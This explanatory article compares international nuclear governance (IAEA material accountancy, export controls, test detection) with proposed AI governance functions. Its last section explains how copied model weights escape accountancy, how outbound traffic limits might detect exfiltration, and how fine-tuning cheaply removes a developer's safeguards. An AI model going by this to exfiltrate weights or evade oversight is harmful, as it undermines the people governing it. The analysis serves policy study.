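# Dividing governance by function: the nuclear model and its limits for AI

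## What does dividing governance by function mean, and why is nuclear governance a model for AI?

Dividing governance by function means giving each task in the control of a technology to a separate body, instead of putting the whole technology under one authority. International nuclear governance is the best-known case. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, exporting governments agree on the conditions for selling nuclear goods. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons take on a legal duty not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspection. The test-ban organisation in Vienna, whose founding treaty has not entered into force, runs a worldwide network of sensors that can detect a nuclear explosion.

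A sale of reactor fuel shows how nuclear governance is divided by function. In RIA Novosti's *Рафаэль Гросси* (2026), an interview with IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi, the journalist asked whether he would monitor a planned delivery of uranium from the company Urenco to Ukraine's nuclear operator. Grossi replied that the agency does not control the delivery or take part in commercial deals. Its work begins when the fuel reaches the plant, where inspectors verify that none of it goes to military use. The IAEA can count the fuel without approving the contract, and separate officials license the export.

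Nuclear governance gives different tasks to separate bodies, and perhaps AI governance could too. The nuclear approach appeals partly for a political reason. The IAEA both promotes and inspects peaceful uses of nuclear energy, a pairing that suits any technology with large civilian benefits. The other reason is physical, because the most capable AI models need scarce and expensive equipment. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each dual-use item (one with both civilian and military uses) under the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. By that measure, AI hardware should be easier to monitor than nuclear equipment. But the comparison covers only equipment, and a finished model is a file that can be copied without a factory.

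### From chips to users

Whether the nuclear pattern works for AI depends on which functions there are to divide, so it helps to go through the steps of producing an AI system.

AI development starts with a handful of companies that design and manufacture chips, processors that carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Operators install thousands of these chips in a data centre, a building with the power supply, cooling and cabling to make them work as one machine. The developer then uses the data centre to train a model, which means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it until its outputs fit a very large body of text, images and other data. This work, called compute, is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 10,000 times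 the figure for its predecessor GPT-2. Writing in 2024, he thought another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030, with a data centre that would draw 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce.

Training produces the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Developers also save intermediate versions, called checkpoints, during training. Further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material then turns the raw model into one that follows instructions, uses software tools and declines certain requests. The developer, and sometimes outsiders, then test the model. At release, the developer either sells access to a model that stays on its own servers or publishes the weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. The last step is use, including by the developer's own staff,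 which may begin well before any release.

Real projects do not always follow this order. Developers test checkpoints during training, train the model again after a bad result, and update models that customers already use. Belfield wants evaluations both during and after training because people often learn what a model can do only once it exists, or even once it is in use. Regulators who want to act earlier therefore need a proxy for capability, and several have chosen the amount of training compute. When Belfield wrote, 10²⁶ FLOP had become the usual threshold for extra scrutiny.

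Three governance functions apply to these steps. Compute accounting tracks who holds AI chips, how much computation they use and for what purpose, so it covers the chips, the data centre and the training run. Model evaluation tests what a trained model can do, tends to do and can be made to do, either at a checkpoint or in finished form. Deployment monitoring tracks how people use a model and what the model does once it is in operation, inside or outside the developer. Belfield's scheme for domestic regulation follows much the same sequence. A developer submits a large training run to a risk assessor before starting it, then carries it out in an audited data centre. Evaluators test the model before release, and oversight continues afterwards to catch unexpected uses and capabilities.

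Compute accounting has an obvious nuclear counterpart in the counting of uranium and plutonium. The other two have looser counterparts. Unlike an AI model, a kilogram of plutonium doesn't have to be tested to find out what it can do.

### One agency or several

The best-known proposal was for a single body that would perform all three AI functions. In spring 2023, three of OpenAI's cofounders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", superintelligence being AI far more capable than any human. Their post described an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment for any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing resources. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea (Klein and Patrick, 2024, *Envisioning a Global Regime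 Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*). The cofounders modeled the authority on the IAEA's inspectors and left out the bodies around the IAEA.

Klein and Patrick, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, thought that within a year the search for a single institution had faded. They expected a "regime complex" instead, meaning a set of overlapping institutions with different members and no one in charge of the whole, as in climate policy. They gave it four functions:

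- building a shared scientific understanding of AI
- setting norms and standards, and bringing national rules closer together
- spreading access to AI and its benefits
- protecting collective security against destabilising uses by states and others

Klein and Patrick favor several bodies partly because of the workload, since governments need progress on all four fronts at once. The bodies also need different members. A scientific panel gains from including every country, while a security arrangement may work only among a few, and some forums need companies to take part. A loose complex can also start from non-binding declarations, without waiting for a treaty that may never come. They acknowledge that with no body above the parts, some tasks get done twice and others not at all, and a government that dislikes one forum can turn to another or set up a rival.

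Maas and Villalobos (2023) divide the field more finely in *International AI Institutions*, a literature review that sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven institutional models: scientific consensus-building; political consensus-building and norm-setting; coordination of policy and regulation; enforcement of standards or restrictions; stabilisation and emergency response; joint international research; and distribution of benefits or access. They use "function" for the purpose or role of a model, and they leave open whether one institution should combine several, citing the IAEA's dual mandate as an example. Creating new bodies modelled on existing ones is only one of five approaches they identify. States can also rely on domestic rules that reach beyond their borders, apply existing international law, adapt existing organisations, or create something without precedent. They warn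 that proposals that draw on organisations several decades old often underestimate how much global governance has changed since.

Both lists sort institutions by purpose, whereas nuclear governance divides them by the object they deal with (a shipment, a stock of material, an explosion). The difference matters because compute accounting, model evaluation and deployment monitoring would all fall largely within Klein and Patrick's security function, or within Maas and Villalobos's enforcement model, and neither list subdivides these categories. The three tasks are much more closely connected than those of a scientific panel and a benefit-sharing fund, which can work side by side without friction because neither needs the other's findings from week to week.

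Belfield comes closer to doing so. He pairs an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, with a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT. The agency would have three tasks, copied from the IAEA's: developing safeguard standards, monitoring and inspecting, and promoting research and access. It would examine individual projects, meaning firms and their data centres. In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed a body that would instead certify whole jurisdictions, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization does; Belfield regards the two as points on a spectrum. The Secure Chips Agreement would press states to comply with the agency's safeguards by allowing only those that do to import state-of-the-art AI chips. It would start with a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique identity, then add custody records with random audits, and later add monitoring features on the chips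 themselves.

This does divide the work between institutions, but the division does not follow the three AI functions. The Secure Chips Agreement would track chip transfers and the agency would audit the data centres that hold the chips, so both would handle compute accounting. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would do the first evaluations, and the agency would later draw on their findings. The agreement is also less like the NPT than its label suggests. It would put a condition on imports, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does when its members make safeguards a requirement of sale. Belfield's proposal in effect combines the treaty and the suppliers' group in one agreement.

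He expects all this to take years or decades, and points out that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. He also says his scenarios depend on better models continuing to need more compute. He concedes that the scenarios would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved sharply or developers learned to spread training over many sites.

### What exists in late 2026

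The existing international bodies on AI gather evidence and hold discussions. The UN General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI in 2025. The 40-member panel issued a preliminary report in July 2026 that warned of harm to users' mental health, destructive uses and difficulties in controlling the technology, according to the Associated Press story *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (Boston 25 News). The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva the same month, with governments, technology companies, academics and civil society taking part, as AFP reported in *World must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future, warns UN chief* (2026). The panel and the dialogue fit the first two models in Maas and Villalobos's scheme, scientific and political consensus-building respectively.

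States have also begun to deal with one another more directly. Ten countries and the EU agreed in 2024 to link their AI safety institutes in a network, but its members test models under national arrangements. The United States proposed that it and China set up a system to notify each other of AI incidents with national security implications (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech*), and it announced such a channel after the two presidents met (Axios, September 2026, "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions"). Beijing could learn through a notification channel that something went wrong in an American laboratory, but the channel gives nobody the right to inspect the laboratory.

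No international body appears to have gained a right to inspect AI developers during the autumn, so inspection powers are still missing. In September, UN Secretary-General Guterres asked the General Assembly to work towards a multilateral framework for AI risk with "credible and independent oversight". He repeated the request to the Security Council on 24 November and also asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Since he was still asking for independent oversight, it presumably does not exist yet.

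Some of the doubt about copying the IAEA comes from its own head, Grossi. RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026) reports in its headline that he opposes global control of AI, but the remarks it quotes are a little milder. He said he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance, because the algorithmic world is too complex for anyone to lump together developments in Russia, China and the United States and pretend to govern them. He called instead for a practical approach with some common criteria, and for work with the leading companies to obtain certain minimum guarantees. Later in July, as a candidate in a debate for UN Secretary-General, he said that some people want an IAEA for AI, but "the diffuse way in which models are developed makes that ..."; Legit.ng's *UN Secretary-General Race* quotes him as preferring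 a collaborative platform for agreeing on rules of behaviour.

Another candidate, Ivonne A-Baki, took the opposite line. An Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga, she told AFP on 16 September that the world must regulate AI. The agency headed its story *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). In the longer version that the Lithuanian outlet Lrytas ran as *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she names AI alongside nuclear weapons as a danger in any third world war and urges Washington and Beijing to reach an agreement, but she describes no institution in her quoted remarks. She also had little support in the Security Council, where she received one vote in favour and eleven against in the informal poll of 29 September, as Europa Press' *Ivonne Baki plantea para la ONU una agenda de paz* reported. A third candidate, Olara Otunnu of Uganda, proposed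 a special body to oversee the UN's own work on AI, in an interview for TASS's *UN secretary-general candidate proposes creating special body on AI*. That body might draw up frameworks for safety and governance, a role well short of inspection.

Grossi's objection and Belfield's supplier figures concern different steps. Belfield finds AI more concentrated than the nuclear trade because very few companies make the chips, while Grossi finds it too diffuse for an inspectorate because a great many people can hold or use a model. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether each function of the IAEA could work for AI than to ask whether there could be an "IAEA for AI".

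### Four tests for a boundary

In "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962), the American economist and political scientist Herbert Simon set out a theory of where complex systems can be divided, using a building as his example. The building's outer walls let no heat through, the walls between rooms let a little through, and the thin partitions between cubicles within a room let through much more. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles within a room quickly reach about the same temperature, while the rooms take far longer to reach a common one. If the rates *r*ᵢⱼ at which heat passes between cubicles *i* and *j* are arranged in a square table, the large values form blocks along the diagonal, one for each room, and the values outside the blocks are small but not zero. Simon called such a system "nearly decomposable". Each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short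 run, and in the long run it depends only on their overall temperature, not on the state of each cubicle.

Simon saw the same pattern in organisations, where people in one department deal mostly with one another. The fuel sale fits this pattern too. The inspector at the plant needs to know only that a shipment is coming and how much it contains. The price, the negotiations and the exporter's reasons for granting a licence do not affect the count, so the exporter does not need to pass them on.

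An inspector, unlike heat, needs permission to cross a wall. A theory of strong and weak links leaves out such questions of access and law, so it must be made more practical before it can help with institutions. The four working tests below are this reference's own and do not come from any treaty, from Simon, or from any of the authors above. They are meant to identify a natural institutional boundary, which is a line around a task that lets one body observe what it is examining and reach findings without relying on another body's data or powers.

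1. Can outsiders identify and count the object? A fuel assembly is a discrete thing with a known quantity of uranium in it. Where two competent inspectors could disagree about how many objects they are looking at, a register means little.
2. Does the object pass through few hands? An inspectorate can cover a few suppliers or sites. It cannot cover everyone with a laptop. Belfield's figures and Grossi's doubts both bear on this test, at different steps of production.
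3. Can the body reach its findings independently? This one stays closest to Simon. An occasional summary from a neighbouring body is a weak link and does no harm. If every finding depends on another agency's records, or on the developer's own account of what it did, the boundary exists only on paper.
4. Does someone have a legal duty to answer? Grossi told RIA Novosti that a country which is party to the NPT has to accept IAEA inspections. An inspector with no such duty behind her is a guest.

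A function that fails one of these tests may still deserve an institution. But that institution would have to rely on others for the data, access or legal force it lacks, and the terms on which they provided it would limit how good its findings could be.

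## How far do nuclear institutions follow the material?

In practice, a nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Neither occurs naturally in usable form, so a state has to produce them in plants that require special equipment and leave traces. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) treats this as the physical basis of nuclear control, because a country that can't get the materials can't build the weapon, and a routine inspection can detect even tiny traces of secret work. The material might also explain why nuclear governance has separate bodies and how the work is divided among them.

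### From the mine to the test site

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are variants of an element with different weights. About 0.7% is uranium-235, the isotope that matters for a bomb, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Processing plants turn the ore into a concentrate called yellowcake. The main inspection system starts after this stage, even though mines are hard to hide. States without nuclear weapons sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covers all their nuclear material in peaceful use but excludes mining and ore processing, according to the *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022). For raw material, the state has to report only certain imports and exports. The full procedures begin once the uranium is pure enough for enrichment or for making fuel.

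Enrichment, which some writers compare to training an AI model, raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, and the IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched from 20%. A plant that can make reactor fuel can usually be adapted to make highly enriched uranium, which is why supplier governments care so much about who gets one. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines reproduced by EDAM (2012), a Turkish think tank, members should not authorise transfers of enrichment or reprocessing plants unless the buyer belongs to the NPT and fully complies with it. Governments make the export decision here too, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out. Once a plant is running, IAEA inspectors can count its centrifuges (the fast-spinning cylinders that separate the isotopes), measure the isotopes in its product and look for stray particles. According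 to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the agency's strength depends on physical checks of this kind.

A fuel factory turns the enriched uranium into pellets, rods and finally assemblies, which inspectors can count. Inside the reactor, some of the uranium-238 captures neutrons and becomes plutonium, so the spent fuel contains a weapons material that was not in the fresh fuel. Nobody can weigh the plutonium there, so inspectors work from operating records, which show how much power the reactor has produced and where each fuel element is. They can also keep the core sealed between refuellings. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the spent fuel and separates the plutonium. From this point the material is a liquid or a powder, so inspectors have to measure it rather than count items.

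To make a weapon, engineers turn the plutonium or uranium into metal parts and assemble them with explosives and electronics. No international body follows the material this far. In a state without nuclear weapons, any material that reaches this step has already gone missing from its declared location, and the IAEA should have noticed earlier. In the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), safeguards do not cover weapons work.

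A nuclear explosion, on the other hand, sends out signals that no fence can stop. To pick them up, the test-ban organisation (CTBTO) will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories when its network is complete. The CTBTO uses four technologies:

- 170 seismic stations, 50 primary and 120 auxiliary, measure shock waves in the ground from an underground test.
- 11 hydroacoustic stations listen for sound waves that cross the ocean.
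- 60 infrasound stations pick up atmospheric sound too low for the human ear.
- 80 radionuclide stations sample radioactive particles from the air, and 40 of them will also detect radioactive noble gases, according to *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*.

The first three kinds of station can show that something exploded, and the radioactive traces can show that the explosion was nuclear. The stations send their data over a secure network to a data centre, which analyses the data and shares both the data and the analyses with states (CTBTO 2025). By November 2025 the organisation had certified 307 of the 337 facilities (Scoop, *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*). The monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

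### How inspectors balance the books

Between the purified uranium and the finished weapon, the IAEA relies mainly on material accountancy, which resembles a warehouse stock check. The agency divides plants into material balance areas, chosen so that the amount of material entering or leaving in each transfer can be determined, as can the amount inside when necessary. The size of an area depends on how accurately its books can balance. If a step of the process involves commercial secrets, the state can ask for a special area around that step, so that inspectors can concentrate on what enters and leaves.

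The operator takes a physical inventory at intervals, typically once a year, and compares it with the records:

material unaccounted for (MUF) = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A hypothetical plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 195 kg. It should then have 505 kg, but the closing inventory is 503 kg, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 2 kg.

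Whether those 2 kg are a cause for concern depends partly on the form of the material. At a site that handles only sealed assemblies, the MUF should be zero, and any other result suggests a mistake or something worse, such as theft. A plant that processes powders and liquids hardly ever gets zero, because every weighing and chemical analysis has some error. The MUF can even be negative, which means the plant appears to have gained plutonium.

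For such plants, inspectors compare the MUF with its standard deviation, σ, which combines the measurement errors in all four terms. If nothing is missing and the errors follow a bell curve, the MUF will lie within 2σ of zero about 95% of the time and within 3σ about 99.7% of the time. The IAEA expects an error of 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for plutonium fuel fabrication and 1% for plutonium reprocessing. On the roughly 500 kg in the invented plant, an error of 0.5% gives a σ of 2.5 kg. The MUF of 2 kg is then well within the 2σ range of ±5 kg and is not proof that material is missing. If the plant could measure to 0.1%, σ would be 0.5 kg, and inspectors would want an explanation for the same 2 kg because it would be four standard deviations from zero.

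Inspectors also need to know how large a loss would be dangerous. The IAEA uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This amount includes material that would be lost in manufacturing, so it differs from the critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal weapon parts. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary adds timeliness goals, which are target times for inspectors to detect a sudden loss.

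| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal weapon parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, including natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

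The detection goals match the danger only roughly. A state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, but the goal is for inspectors to notice missing plutonium within a month. No property of plutonium makes a month the right interval. It presumably reflects how often the agency could afford to visit and how often operators would accept visits.

Accountancy also gets weaker as plants get bigger. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 800 kg of plutonium in a period. At the expected error of 1%, σ is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity, and an alarm set at 2σ goes off only above 16 kg. If someone removed exactly 8 kg, the alarm would go off about 16% of the time. At the smaller plant, with a σ of 2.5 kg and an alarm at 5 kg, the same theft would set it off about 88% of the time. The IAEA's 2001 glossary counts a detection probability of 90% as high and 20% as low. Operators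 of large plants can make detection more likely by sharing their data almost continuously and calculating the material balance more often.

A thief who understands the statistics has two options. He can take the material and let the loss appear in the books, hoping that measurement error will cover it. Or he can leave the books as they are, in which case they show plutonium in containers that no longer hold it. The balance will look perfect, and only a look inside the right container will reveal the theft. For that case the IAEA has a formula for how many containers to check:

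*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*))

Here *N* is the number of containers, *d* is the number the thief must empty to collect a significant quantity, and β is the chance inspectors will accept of missing the theft. With 100 cans of 2 kg each, the thief has to empty four to get 8 kg. If inspectors accept a 10% chance of missing the theft, they have to open 44 cans. If the thief takes a little from many cans instead, inspectors need more precise instruments, because each can is only slightly short. Seals and cameras help between visits.

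Even with these tools, the agency has missed its own targets. In 2000 it fully met the quantity goal at 88% of the 276 facilities that held plutonium or highly enriched uranium and the timeliness goals at 85%, according to FDD (2017), a Washington think tank.

Still, accountancy works well enough for an institution to depend on it, because nobody can copy nuclear material. When a kilogram of plutonium moves, the place it left has a kilogram less. Reactors create plutonium and use up uranium, and some isotopes decay in storage, but physicists know the rates, so accountants can record these changes too. Material enters and leaves plants at points where someone can weigh it. Inspectors can therefore get the information they need by checking what crosses the boundary of a material balance area, without knowing what the operator intends.

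### Which nuclear tasks pass the four tests?

Material accountancy passes the first test because outsiders can identify and count the material, although less precisely at large plants. It also passes the second, because one inspectorate could visit the 276 facilities that had weapons-usable material in 2000, even though that was a lot for it to cover.

The test of independence is harder. Accountancy starts with the operator's measurements and the state's reports, and every state with a comprehensive agreement must run its own accounting system. Inspectors then take their own samples, analyse them in IAEA laboratories and check the operator's instruments. They can also calculate their own version of the MUF, but it uses the operator's figure for any group of items they have not measured. The IAEA therefore audits accounts kept by others rather than keeping a separate set, which is good enough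 as long as the inspectors choose what to measure.

Countries have different legal duties to accept IAEA safeguards, and NPT members without nuclear weapons have the broadest. In India, Israel and Pakistan the IAEA inspects only items covered by specific agreements, and in the five nuclear-weapon states it inspects only selected facilities that the governments have offered, as NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reported. A kilogram of plutonium at a civilian plant in Japan is therefore under safeguards, while an identical kilogram in China might not be.

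Test detection has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The monitoring network works without any help from the state that sets off the explosion, so its findings are highly independent. North Korea never signed the test-ban treaty, but the stations still recorded its tests. The legal side is much weaker. In late 2025 the treaty had 187 signatories and 178 ratifications, but it still needed nine more ratifications from a list of 44 named states to enter into force. Until then the CTBTO can't carry out on-site inspections. The CTBTO (2026) described maintaining the existing network over the long term and bringing the treaty into force as central concerns of its work in 2025.

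Export control is the least independent of the functions. Its objects are identifiable and the suppliers are few, and under the NPT all parties must refuse to provide nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material is under safeguards. However, a supplier cannot verify on its own that a buyer is meeting that condition, so the suppliers' guidelines rely on the IAEA. Members should refuse enrichment or reprocessing technology to a state while the agency's board is considering a report from its secretariat that the state has breached its safeguards agreement. In Simon's terms this is a weak link between rooms, because the IAEA occasionally passes one kind of finding to the exporters and neither has to run the other's operation.

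Enforcement again falls to a different body. IAEA inspectors report to the agency's Board of Governors, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies, emphasises that the IAEA has no authority to act on its findings directly and that decisions on sanctions or force belong to the Council. The IAEA can therefore reach a finding on its own, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto sanctions or force in response.

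### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

All of this concerns material that a state has declared. In the late 1980s Iraq had a safeguards agreement and declared facilities, but it also had a secret nuclear weapons programme. Afina and Lewis call Iraq the exception to the IAEA's otherwise extraordinary record. Inspectors can account for every declared gram and still learn nothing about a plant the state has not declared.

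In 1993 the IAEA started Programme 93+2 to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. The programme led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that gives the agency more information and wider access. OMB.report's *Draft Handbook for Sites*, a guide to the American version, covers uranium mines, factories that make nuclear equipment, trade in specified equipment and some fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material. In the protocol for Britain, the UK government (2018) agreed to provide information on uranium at the start of the fuel cycle without "detailed nuclear material accountancy". It must also report exports of such uranium to a non-nuclear-weapon state once they exceed ten tonnes in a year, which is also the amount of natural uranium in one significant quantity.

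This extends the IAEA's work well beyond its material balance areas. Its analysts now combine the accounts with information on mines, manufacturing, trade and research to try to work out the routes by which a particular state could get enough material for a bomb. One such route in the agency's glossary starts with declared spent fuel, passes through secret reprocessing at a declared plant and ends with conversion to metal at an undeclared site, so no single material balance area contains all of it. The agency also examines some of the equipment sales that supplier governments license, so the line between safeguards and export control is less sharp than it was before Iraq.

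The wider field has weaker legal support. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that the protocol is voluntary, so the states that cause most concern can decline the most intrusive inspections. The United States accepted it but, under Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules, excluded locations of direct national security significance. The effect shows in the IAEA's annual conclusions. According to Hiroshima for Peace figures for the early 2020s, the agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 72 countries. It could draw that conclusion only about declared material in another 60, where it was still evaluating whether there were undeclared activities, and in 45 that had no protocol in force.

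Even the protocol doesn't cover weapon design. When the IAEA estimates how fast a state could make bomb parts, it assumes that the state has already built and tested all the non-nuclear components and practised the metalwork on substitute materials. A team can do that work without any plutonium, so no material balance would change, and the monitoring stations would record nothing unless there was a nuclear explosion. Material control therefore follows only the one ingredient that a weapons programme can't do without, which has mostly been enough for nuclear weapons.

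### One reactor, several authorities

The same reactor comes under different kinds of authority for different purposes, so the material alone does not determine the institutions. International inspectors check that nobody diverts its fuel, but a national regulator decides whether it is safe to run. The IAEA publishes safety principles, organises reviews and runs an emergency centre, but governments have kept it from becoming the regulator. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) gives two of their reasons. A binding global minimum safety standard might be hard to improve later, and a multilateral regulator might blur the principle that the state with jurisdiction over a plant is responsible for overseeing it.

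The IAEA has no statutory mandate for nuclear security, meaning protection against theft and sabotage. It became involved in the 1970s, when it realised that the items under safeguards also needed effective physical protection, and a convention on this followed in 1980. The guards protecting a container of plutonium answer to their own state, even when IAEA inspectors check the same container.

Other arrangements divide the work by territory. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, checks civilian material in its member states, and Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency in 1991 to account for each other's. Both do much the same job as the IAEA on the same material, and the IAEA has agreements with both under which it still verifies the results itself. A regional authority takes over accounting tasks that each country would otherwise perform alone. There are therefore up to three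 layers of accounting (operator, national or regional authority, IAEA), though nothing in the physics of the material requires three. Neighbours may trust a count more if they helped to make it. Argentina and Brazil had been rivals, each with its own nuclear programme, and the joint agency let each see what the other had.

The IAEA's oldest task, set by its statute, is to spread the benefits of atomic energy. The statute also requires it to ensure, so far as it is able, that its assistance serves no military purpose. An agency with both tasks may help a country train nuclear engineers and later have to inspect what they build. Law and Ho (2023), in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?*, examine this combination of promotion and control as a possible lesson for AI, and not simply as a conflict of interest. But two of the studies they cite, Fuhrmann's *Spreading temptation*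 (2009) and Brown and Kaplow's *Talking peace, making weapons* (2014), connect peaceful nuclear assistance with the pursuit of weapons.

In *Inspectors for Peace* (2022), a history of the IAEA, Elisabeth Röhrlich argues that the agency's technical assistance and safeguards depended on each other. Melina Antonia Buns explains the argument in a discussion of the book by Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues (2024), in *Roundtable Review 15-24*. Technical assistance was what first attracted most states to the agency, and the broad membership gave safeguards a much larger reach. Scientific exchange also gave rival governments a reason to keep talking during the Cold War. To sustain this arrangement, the agency presented itself as a purely technical body, an image Röhrlich considers a myth.

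In their reviews, Toshihiro Higuchi thinks the book neglects the other international organisations in the nuclear field, and Akira Kurosaki questions how worried the IAEA's leaders really were about its survival. Neither objection undermines the case for a basic bargain between poorer members, who wanted reactors and isotopes, and richer ones, who wanted inspections. The agency's funding is decent evidence of that bargain. Members must pay for safeguards, while technical assistance relies on voluntary contributions. The two tasks share a building and a director general but are funded separately, so the bargain produced a boundary inside one agency where one might have expected two agencies.

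### Negotiated lines

Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line lay between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology. Governments, lawyers and engineers negotiated the thresholds rather than finding them in the technology. States adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were not necessarily the most foolproof ones. Röhrlich is responding to the common argument that nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and dangerous uses and that AI has none.

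Several of the IAEA's rules support her view. Neptunium can sustain a chain reaction and americium might also be usable in a nuclear explosive, but neither belongs to the agency's statutory categories of nuclear material, so it monitors them under a separate scheme. A state with a comprehensive agreement may withdraw uranium from safeguards to power a submarine, as long as it makes an arrangement with the IAEA and does not use the uranium for explosives. Uranium enriched to 19.9% is classed as "low enriched" and uranium at 20% as "high enriched", though the metal's properties do not change sharply between the two.

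The agency's early history supports her too. The IAEA hired its first inspector only two years after it was founded in 1957 and carried out its first inspection in 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors for Peace*, a review of her book. Röhrlich writes that the founders "had neither envisioned, nor explicitly excluded, a global nonproliferation mandate" (quoted in Toynbee Prize Foundation, 2024). Plutonium's properties did not change between 1957 and 1970. The agency became the general inspector of the nuclear world because the NPT gave it the job. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, similarly argues that states acted together on nuclear weapons only after they had agreed on what the threat was and that it was credible.

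Still, the negotiators could not draw their lines just anywhere. They could start full safeguards at the mine or after it, because uranium can be measured at either point. They could not have set up a comparable inspectorate for weapon design, which leaves so little to measure, and nobody has done so in more than sixty years of inspections. Physics determined which tasks an outside body could do with confidence, most clearly for counting material and detecting explosions. Nearly everything else was a political decision, including which countries had to submit, how quickly inspectors should notice a loss, who would punish it, and why safety remained a national responsibility while safeguards went to the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna. When two states with identical reactors have different obligations, the reactors cannot explain the difference. But if no state has accepted a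 certain kind of inspection, the reason may be that inspectors would have nothing to examine.

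## What changes when the thing governed is software?

Nuclear inspectors can account for plutonium because it has a weight and a location. A trained AI model is a file of numbers that anyone who has it can copy. Developers also build models in repeating cycles, one model serves many purposes, and its abilities increase gradually. These properties create problems for different parts of the nuclear model. Copying prevents inspectors from keeping a reliable count, for example, while the repeating cycles blur the lines between compute accounting, model evaluation and deployment monitoring.

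### A theft with nothing missing

A model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, fits in a file of about one terabyte if each parameter takes up one byte. A portable drive can hold that file, and a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer it in a little over two hours.

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Suppose a laboratory starts the year with one copy of its model, declares no receipts or shipments, and ends the year with one copy. In the IAEA's equation, the material unaccounted for is 1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0, and it would still be zero if an employee had taken a duplicate home. More precise measurement would help at a plutonium plant, but it wouldn't reveal this theft because the count is already exact. Sampling doesn't help either, because inspectors would find no file missing even if they checked every server. The sampling formula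 for detecting emptied containers divides by *d*, the number of containers a thief must empty, which is zero for weights.

Inspectors could still monitor the data leaving a data centre. If the centre limited outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 100 days to remove a terabyte, and someone might notice the traffic. The IAEA uses seals and cameras only to support its counts of nuclear material, but inspectors would have to rely on surveillance alone for model weights. The developer would also own the traffic logs, so an outside body could not easily reach its own findings.

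Even the number of models is uncertain. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint of any file, called a hash, and two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. But if someone slightly alters one of a model's trillion numbers, the hash changes completely while the model behaves as before. A register of hashes could therefore identify exact copies of a file but couldn't track a model through small changes. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, makes models even harder to count. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that it can remove a developer's safeguards easily and cheaply. One inspector might record the result as a new model and another as a modified version of the old one.

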